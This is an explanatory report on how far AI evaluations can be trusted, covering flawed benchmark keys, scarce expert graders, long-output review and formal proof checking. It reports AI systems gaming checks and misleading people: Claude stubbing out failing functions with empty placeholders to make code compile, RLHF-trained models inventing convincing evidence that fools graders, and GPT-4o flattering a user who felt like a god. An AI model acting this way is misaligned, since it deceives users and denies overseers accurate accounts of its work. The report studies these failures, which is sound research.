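The benchmark's makers responded by revising their paper and running their own checks. On a health-focused subset, they put the rate of disagreement among experts at 18%, or 25% under a stricter count. These figures contradict FutureHouse's less than they seem to, because FutureHouse measured conflict with published papers rather than disagreement among experts. Even 18% is a lot for a benchmark whose makers promised unambiguous answers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later revised the benchmark systematically in *HLE-Verified*, and Ansari and colleagues note that scores rose substantially as a result.

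Experts had also vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total.

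Known errors were less common in the hardest problems. Epoch corrected or removed 38% of the problems in Tier 4, the research-level set, and 43% of the rest. Authors may have taken more care over the hardest problems, or the errors in them may be harder to find. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

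### When software tests serve as the key

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem, although they usually use software tests instead of a written answer. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in public software projects. The grader runs tests that the model cannot see, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

OpenAI knew by 2024 that some of these tests were unfair. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems after passing an onboarding test. Three developers labelled each problem separately, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI took the 500 for SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

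Many of the problems that survived were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 problems to be materially flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. Another 18.8% tested for features that the description hadn't requested, and 5.1% had other faults.

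The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. However, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible problems and that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Memorised solutions can therefore raise a score even as unfair tests lower it. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since leaked answers can make rivals look better, but others can inspect the specific faulty tests.

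OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents with human supervision judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

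By then, the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. One reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents identified it in only 4.1%. Audits that start from a model's failures will tend to miss these false acceptances.

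### Carelessness, cost and keys nobody can write

Carelessness could explain some benchmark errors without any capability gap, and better editing would remove them. A few minutes' thought would have shown that −√2 was impossible, and PRISM-Physics contained a question about an electron's time of flight that gave neither a distance nor a speed.

Three trained developers had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and expert researchers wrote CMT-Benchmark, where auditors still found faults in 30 of the 50 questions. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for the faults in either benchmark. Specialists tend to leave out assumptions that everyone in their subfield makes, and a reviewer from the same subfield may fill them in without noticing. If a strong model repeatedly fails a question, that is a reason to check the question again.

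But once the auditors looked closely, they repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of the 21 in CritPt, and Epoch corrected 135 of its 147. Experts could therefore write most of these keys correctly, and the main limit these audits reveal is that even well-funded builders had not spent enough expert time on them.

For some questions, experts could not write a correct key even with more time. Where the scientific literature conflicts, as it may for some of the answers that FutureHouse found open to interpretation, a reliable key requires further research. An unsolved problem has no key at all. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes using unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. One of Epoch AI's sets has 68 open problems that call for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. People still have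 to check that each problem is stated correctly. An AI system translated 18 of the statements into Lean, and Epoch AI acknowledges that these translations may contain errors.

The audits could not have shown how many answer keys humans are unable to write correctly. An auditor can call a key wrong only after recognising that another answer is better, or that the question has no single answer. If the model were right for reasons no auditor could follow, the auditor would probably record its answer as an error.

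The physicists could generally follow GPT-5.6 Sol well enough to say where it went wrong. On one question, it correctly found the three numbers it needed (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. On another, it overlooked a special case that the question explicitly allowed. A specialist can explain these mistakes once they are found, which suggests that the capability gap on these questions was still small or absent.

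All of these audits except the one of SWE-bench Verified used some AI assistance. OpenAI argues that flaws have recently become easier to detect because better models can inspect tests and solutions in more depth. This help is valuable as long as people can confirm what the models find. If they can't, they have to rely on a system that may make the same mistakes as the one being tested. The Yale team already had to leave 14 of CritPt's 70 challenges unaudited because it didn't have enough experts in the right subfields.

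## Fewer qualified human graders and more mistakes

As AI systems take on harder tasks, fewer people are qualified to grade answers that have no answer key. Qualified graders also make more mistakes, because the errors that remain in the AI's answers are harder to see. Money can ease the shortage of graders, but even the best-qualified grader can accept a convincing wrong answer.

### The shrinking pool

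In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions they called "Google-proof" because a search engine wasn't supposed to be enough to answer them. Checking an answer therefore required someone trained in the subject. Epoch AI now regards GPQA as clearly saturated, and even fewer people can check the answers to its harder successors.

Two experiments show how the cost of each judgement grows. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) paid freelancers to judge answers to reading questions and students to judge short programs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals judge work from their own occupations, such as slides and spreadsheets.

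| Graders | What they judged | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors | An answer to a question about a long text | Up to 3 minutes | $1.50 to $3 |
| Computer science and electronic engineering students | A short program | Up to 10 minutes | $1 to $9 |
| Professionals in the relevant occupation | A finished piece of work | 109 minutes on average | About $86 |

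The professionals' time costs about $47 an hour, and the freelancers earned the equivalent of $30 to $60 an hour, so the higher cost per judgement comes mostly from the extra time. However, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the $47 figure from median wages, which they think understates what such experienced people cost.

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. OpenAI collected three attempts from each model on each of the 220 public tasks and had three people grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At the average time per comparison, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000.

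When OpenAI recruited professionals such as nurses, lawyers and engineers to write tasks, it accepted fewer than 10% of applicants and still had at least five qualified people for every occupation. Experts are harder to find in research specialties, which are much smaller. Humanity's Last Exam had fewer than ten contributors per subject on average, assuming each contributed to only one subject, and the Yale physics team ran short of specialists for CritPt.

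Epoch AI suggests using groups of people who already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI proposes doing the same with conference papers, law review articles and short-story contests. Evaluators would get experienced judges without having to recruit and train them, but this doesn't add to the number of qualified judges, and those judges learned from human work and the mistakes people make.

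### Why experts disagree about better work

In GDPval, expert graders saw a request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the average difference between their scores. It was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader. Both figures were highest for the least capable models.

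Agreement between graders should fall as models approach human quality, even if the graders remain just as perceptive. Suppose each grader sees the true difference in quality between two pieces of work plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and there are no ties, the results are as follows.

| True difference in quality | Chance that a grader prefers the better work | Chance that two graders agree |
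|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 98% | 96% |
| 1σ | 84% | 73% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 57% |
| None | Neither is better | 50% |

The graders are equally good in every row. They agree less because there is less difference for them to see.

A second cause is that weaker models lose more consistently. GPT-4o beat the human professional in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 39.0%. Two graders who ignored the work and picked the model's version at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o but only 52% about GPT-5. High agreement about a weak model is therefore poor evidence of how well graders can tell one piece of work from another.

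Experts can also disagree because they value different things. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. An expert who cares most about clear slides may rank the two differently from one who cares most about correct figures, without either being wrong.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to regrade tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these second ratings, the new grader contradicted the original result and preferred the model's work to the human's. The most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker, and graders judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings. There is no independent standard for settling which grader was right when they disagreed.

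Graders also disagree when there is no capability gap. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) studied quizzes from introductory calculus courses, which the teaching assistants who grade them can presumably solve. Human graders still disagreed noticeably, especially on borderline or unconventional answers. Low agreement is therefore not proof that graders have fallen behind. Graders can also share mistakes, so they may be wrong even when they agree.

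Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because evaluators could replace the human professional's work with a strong model's work and keep comparing. This would address saturation, but graders would then be comparing two pieces of work that might both be better than their own, and the differences could be too small for them to see reliably. GDPval's automated grader isn't an obvious solution, since AI graders have their own biases, and this one agreed less with the experts when grading work from the more capable OpenAI models.

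### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the main model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve of confident, well-argued mistakes, the main model may learn to produce them.

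One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of roughly 4,000 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One had learned from users' general preferences between models' replies on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

For the other task, programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students who would grade the programs. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

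Thirty-five freelancers graded answers to the reading questions, and 10 students graded the programs. They judged the answers models gave to 250 questions per task before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each answer. They earned more for correct judgements, and the students could run the programs and write their own tests.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
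|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, before | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, after | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so that the comparison is fair. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the graders were wrong more than half the time.

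The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

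*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later challenged the experiment. It found that the training code had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the texts. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was realistic, because human graders also lack the time to check everything.

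Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer main model, and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model earning higher rewards without giving better answers. They did not retest the other two set-ups, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They also did not repeat the part of the study with human graders.

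The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the finding about graders much less. Whatever caused the models to write as they did, people who saw the new answers accepted far more of the wrong ones. This result from human graders gives some support to the earlier finding that AI judges miss more errors when a more capable model wrote the answer. But Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing without becoming more capable, so their experiment doesn't show how graders' errors change as models become more capable.

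Evidence also comes from a widely used product. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model encouraged the idea. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but attribute this to feedback from ordinary users, who differ from hired graders.

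Graders can also falsely reject good answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that people who cannot fully understand a model's answer may rate it very poorly even when it is correct or insightful. Training on such ratings could discourage the model from giving answers that its graders can't follow. The textbook presents no measurements of this effect.

### Persuasion by AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The experts competed against the AI, and the audience was 6,923 people from an online survey platform. On UK policy questions, AI systems changed people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus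 to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by presenting more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, this fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

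None of this shows that an AI system could persuade a mathematician to accept a false proof, because many policy questions have no single right answer and changing someone's opinion is different from causing a grading error. Expertise may offer some protection, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

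The most relevant result for grading is that people couldn't tell when they were being given false information. A long justification may make a grader feel well informed without giving them better grounds for accepting the answer. Evaluators could reduce this risk by limiting the length of justifications or hiding them, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test either measure on graders.

### Time, style and fatigue

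Time limits explain many of the mistakes in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Few people can read nearly 4,000 words in three minutes, let alone check an argument against them. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so the questions were well within human ability. More time would probably have helped the graders a great deal, but nobody measured this because each task had only one time limit. Wen and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's users may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

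Graders short of time tend to judge an answer by how it looks. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. In GDPval, OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate by five points with a prompt that told it to check its work thoroughly and gave detailed instructions, mostly about layout and formatting. It was reasonable for graders to reward good formatting, since it is part of professional work, but the score rose without any change to the model itself.

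Hiding the models' names doesn't fully prevent bias either. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Yu and colleagues plausibly blame heavy workloads for declining quality and consistency in grading large calculus courses, but they did not measure the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that human persuaders became less effective over a series of conversations. That result may not apply to graders who spend nearly two hours on each piece of work.

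### Remedies

As with repeated automatic grading, adding graders helps only if each is right more often than not. Suppose that three people had independently judged each wrong program in Wen and colleagues' experiment, with the majority deciding, and that every wrong program was equally deceptive. False acceptances would have fallen from 30% to 21% before the model's training, but only from 48% to 47% after it. Under the same assumptions, false acceptances of wrong answers from the reading model trained with the task-specific reward would have risen from 65% to 72%. Extra graders therefore help least with the most convincing mistakes, which evaluators most need to catch.

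AI tools can help graders, but the graders then have to notice when the tool is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this by planting errors in an AI judge's output on teaching videos and asking education experts to check that output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct output. They changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's in only 21% of cases where it was wrong and 17% where it was right, so the tool had limited influence on their ratings, whether harmful or helpful.

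There is little direct evidence that training graders works. Wen and colleagues gave their graders practice examples, and GDPval's task writers had to complete training and pass a quiz, but neither experiment compared trained people with untrained ones. The closest measurement comes from a study of persuasion, in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one percentage point, which could have been chance.

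## The cost of checking long outputs

A grader who can judge any single step of an answer may not have time to judge all of them. AI systems now write codebases and research reports with thousands of steps, and the chance of an error somewhere grows with length.

### How errors add up

Suppose that an output has N steps and that each step has a chance ε of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the whole output is flawless is

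(1 − ε)^N

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, an output of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of being flawless, and one of 10,000 steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. To keep the same chance of a flawless output, a system that writes ten times as much has to make a tenth as many errors per step.

If the 1,000 steps contain a single error, a reviewer who reads a random tenth of them has a one in ten chance of finding it. The table shows how the same reviewer does when there are more errors, assuming they recognise every error they read.

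| Errors in 1,000 steps | Chance of finding at least one | Average number left after fixing those found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 9 |
| 30 | 96% | 27 |

Checking a sample of the steps is a good way to reject bad work, because a reviewer will almost certainly notice that an output with 30 errors is unreliable. Sampling also works when the steps don't depend on each other. If a model labels 1,000 transactions, one wrong label affects one transaction, and a random sample gives a fair estimate of how many labels are wrong.

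Checking only a sample fails when a single error spoils the whole output, as in a proof or a program that protects passwords. If a reviewer knows that each line of a 1,000-line output has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, reading 100 lines and finding no errors raises the chance that the output is flawless from 37% to only 41%.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on an unknown error rate: after n checks without an error, the limit is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. By this rule, the 70 correct acceptances that Zheng and Hsu recorded show only that at least 96% of the answers their graders accept are right. A 1,000-step output has a 95% chance of being flawless only if the error rate per step is about 0.005% or lower, and establishing that would take almost 60,000 checks without an error.

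These figures also assume that reviewers pick steps at random, but people usually read whole files or chapters. If ten errors are all in one of ten chapters, a reviewer who reads one chapter has a 10% chance of finding any of them, not 65%.

### When writing becomes cheap

The time needed to check an output grows at least in proportion to its length. It can grow faster because the steps also have to be consistent with one another. An output of 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of steps that could conflict, and one of 10,000 steps has about 50 million.

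Suppose a team spends four hours writing each change to a program and one hour reviewing it. In 100 hours, it finishes 20 changes. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the team can finish 71. Even if writing takes no time, the limit is 100, and everyone spends the whole day reviewing. If the team still sets aside only 20 hours for review, it has to let unreviewed changes pile up or review each one faster.

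*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which another developer usually reviews before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

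Among developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably doesn't account for all of this increase. After adjusting for company-wide changes, the study's main estimate is that AI increased pull requests 1.46-fold.

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and each pull request received less human review.

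| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

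The thinner review caused no visible harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects. Developers also have to notice a fault before they reverse the change, and they may notice fewer faults when they read less code.

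*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that developers had to fix 4.5% of merged pull requests from AI agents within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. The information available at merging barely helped predict which changes would need a fix, so reviewers would have trouble choosing which ones to read.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' open-source projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell below 30%. But the same group's rate was only about 50% before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the shortfall.

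### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

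The change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours to read them, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original but relied mainly on other checks:

- Bun's existing test suite did not depend on the language Bun was written in. On one Linux system, it ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner made sure that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.
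- At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.
- The Rust compiler rejects some common memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. It produced about 16,000 errors of all kinds, which Claude then worked through.

Code can pass a check without working. When Sumner asked Claude to make everything compile, Claude replaced some failing functions with empty placeholders. He had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop such workarounds.

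The finished port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, the translated code performed a necessary action inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so a feature worked in developers' test builds but failed for users. In another, a temporary value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some projects exceeded.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding Bun's parsers generated inputs continuously. The parsers had processed 100 billion of these by July, which led to about 15 more fixes. The port also fixes 128 bugs in the old version. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the port since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy.

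The port is strong evidence that a team can safely ship a very large change without reading every line. But it was unusually easy to check, because the old program already defined the right behaviour and the tests already existed. Most new software has neither advantage. The count of 19 faults also includes only those that somebody noticed.

### Passing tests and being accepted

Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, may reject code that passes its tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each solution.

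Maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the solutions that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Maintainers refused some solutions over style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke something else.

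The difference is larger when expressed as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are long.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 pull requests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that none were ready to merge. Four had passed every test written by the original developers, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a pull request acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers had typically spent on the whole task.

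The agents in both studies had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and newer models may do better. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. A small check supported this assumption, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that fail correct fixes, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

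### Checking research reports

Research reports can't be checked by running a test suite, so somebody has to compare their claims with the evidence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. The specialists were unaware that 143 of the claims had known answers, including 120 that the researchers had deliberately made false.

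The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists must have missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, even though they knew the subject and had to pass hidden checks to receive full pay.

The specialists did much better when they could examine an AI checker's verdict and evidence. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%. But in the first round, they corrected none of the 16 claims that both the specialist and the checker had got wrong.

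Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The rate for whole reports is probably lower, because Huang and colleagues chose important and risky claims. Checking 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim, and some reports contain hundreds of claims.

Other checks are far quicker. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), annotators spent 10 to 20 seconds on each claim or action by an AI research agent. They worked from the agent's research record and the web pages it had used, whereas the DeepFact specialists had to consider the wider scientific literature. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), a typical literature report from the AI tool Asta has 1,500 to 4,000 words and about 75 citations. Checking all the citations would take around 20 minutes at the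 annotators' pace and more than 30 hours at the specialists' pace.

A quick check can confirm that a cited page supports a sentence, but it may miss contrary evidence elsewhere. *DEER* (2025) notes that existing citation checkers usually skip sentences without a citation, so they have nothing to check in a report that cites no sources. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports that one commercial agent produced after reviewing its own draft had no citations.

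Huang and colleagues also built an automatic checker that agreed with their final labels 83.4% of the time. It cost $1.16 per claim, much less than 25 minutes of an expert's time. However, versions of the checker had proposed many of the revisions to those labels, so the agreement rate is probably inflated.

### Reading the specification

Mechanical checks reduce how much people have to read, but each one verifies only something narrow. Types, which are rules about what kinds of data a program may combine, let a compiler rule out certain errors everywhere in the code, but they don't show that the program does what its users want. Tests show how the program behaves on the cases someone chose. A reproducible run shows that the same code and data give the same number again.

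Even a reproducible number can be misleading. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Almost all of them would pass if a reader only searched the agent's files for the number or reran the code. The reader also has to check that each number comes from the experiment, measure and run that the text describes.

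The specification of what the output is supposed to do therefore becomes the most important thing for people to read. It is often much shorter than the output. For a formal proof, it is just the statement of the theorem.

AI systems increasingly write the tests that serve as a program's specification, so it matters more that people read those tests. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests produced from the same model context may share the same mistaken assumptions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes that coding agents made to speed up programs. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the intended speedup, while 9 had no significant benefit or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the new code was faster.

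Old tests can also mislead. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests written with agents were less likely than human ones to change or delete existing tests. If a program's intended behaviour changes but its tests don't, the tests gradually end up checking for outdated behaviour.

The specification for Bun's port was the old program, including its mistakes. Claude copied an indexing error from the Zig code, and the lower limit on file names then exposed it. Reading the specification first would have helped little in this case, because it consisted of half a million lines of Zig and more than 4,000 test files.

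## Refereeing mathematical proofs that people cannot fully check

Mathematical proofs should be the easiest long outputs to check, because each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. Journals rely on referees to read a proof before publication, but these specialists have limited time. Computers have made refereeing harder for fifty years, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce major proofs that nobody claims to have read in full.

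### Computer proofs before AI

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly two thousand configurations and having a computer check them. Referees could follow the reduction, but they had to trust the program that checked the configurations. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recounts that critics soon asked whether a proof that no mathematician had checked in full was still a proof. Haken said in 1978 that the computer could have printed everything, perhaps on 30,000 pages, and asked who would have wanted to see it.

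Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture prompted the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, to set rules for proofs that people cannot fully check. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Hales submitted a long written argument and a large body of computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were almost certain the proof was right but could not certify all the calculations.

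The *Annals* adopted a policy under which referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the usual way. They don't have to check the computer part line by line, and may instead examine how the authors guarded against rounding errors, programming mistakes and faulty hardware.

Hales wanted more than near certainty, so he started Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole proof in a language that a computer could check step by step. Once the project finished in 2014, confidence in the steps no longer depended on how much the referees had managed to read. Gamburd points out that people devised the strategy of both proofs and could explain it to one another.

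### What a proof checker checks

Most of the recent AI proofs with a formal version use the proof language Lean. A formal proof in Lean has three parts. The definitions fix what each term means, and many of them come from Mathlib, a library that the Lean community maintains. The statement uses those definitions to express the theorem. The proof term is a complete record of the reasoning, in which every step applies an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. A small program called the kernel accepts this record only if every step obeys the rules and the result is exactly the statement.

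The kernel is the main program that people have to trust. An AI system can find a proof by any method, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. Whoever writes the proof can still leave a gap, either by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an extra axiom. Lean can list both, so a reader can quickly check for them.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, which can be harder than it sounds. In Mathlib, any number divided by zero is zero, so a formula that is meaningless on paper can have a definite value in Lean. And if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

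A formal proof can also cover less than its title suggests. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) reduces a famous question about fluids to a simpler condition and comes with a Lean library. The paper acknowledges that the library contains nothing representing the fluid equations. Lean checked theorems about sequences and functions of real numbers, but the connection to fluids rests on assumptions that a reader has to judge.

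Readers who want to rely on the written proof as well need someone to confirm that the formal proof matches it. AI systems now do much of the translation into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, used a small example to show what can go wrong. They took a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and supplied a false proof of it. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1.

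When asked to write this argument in Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody could prove whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning the equations break down after a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

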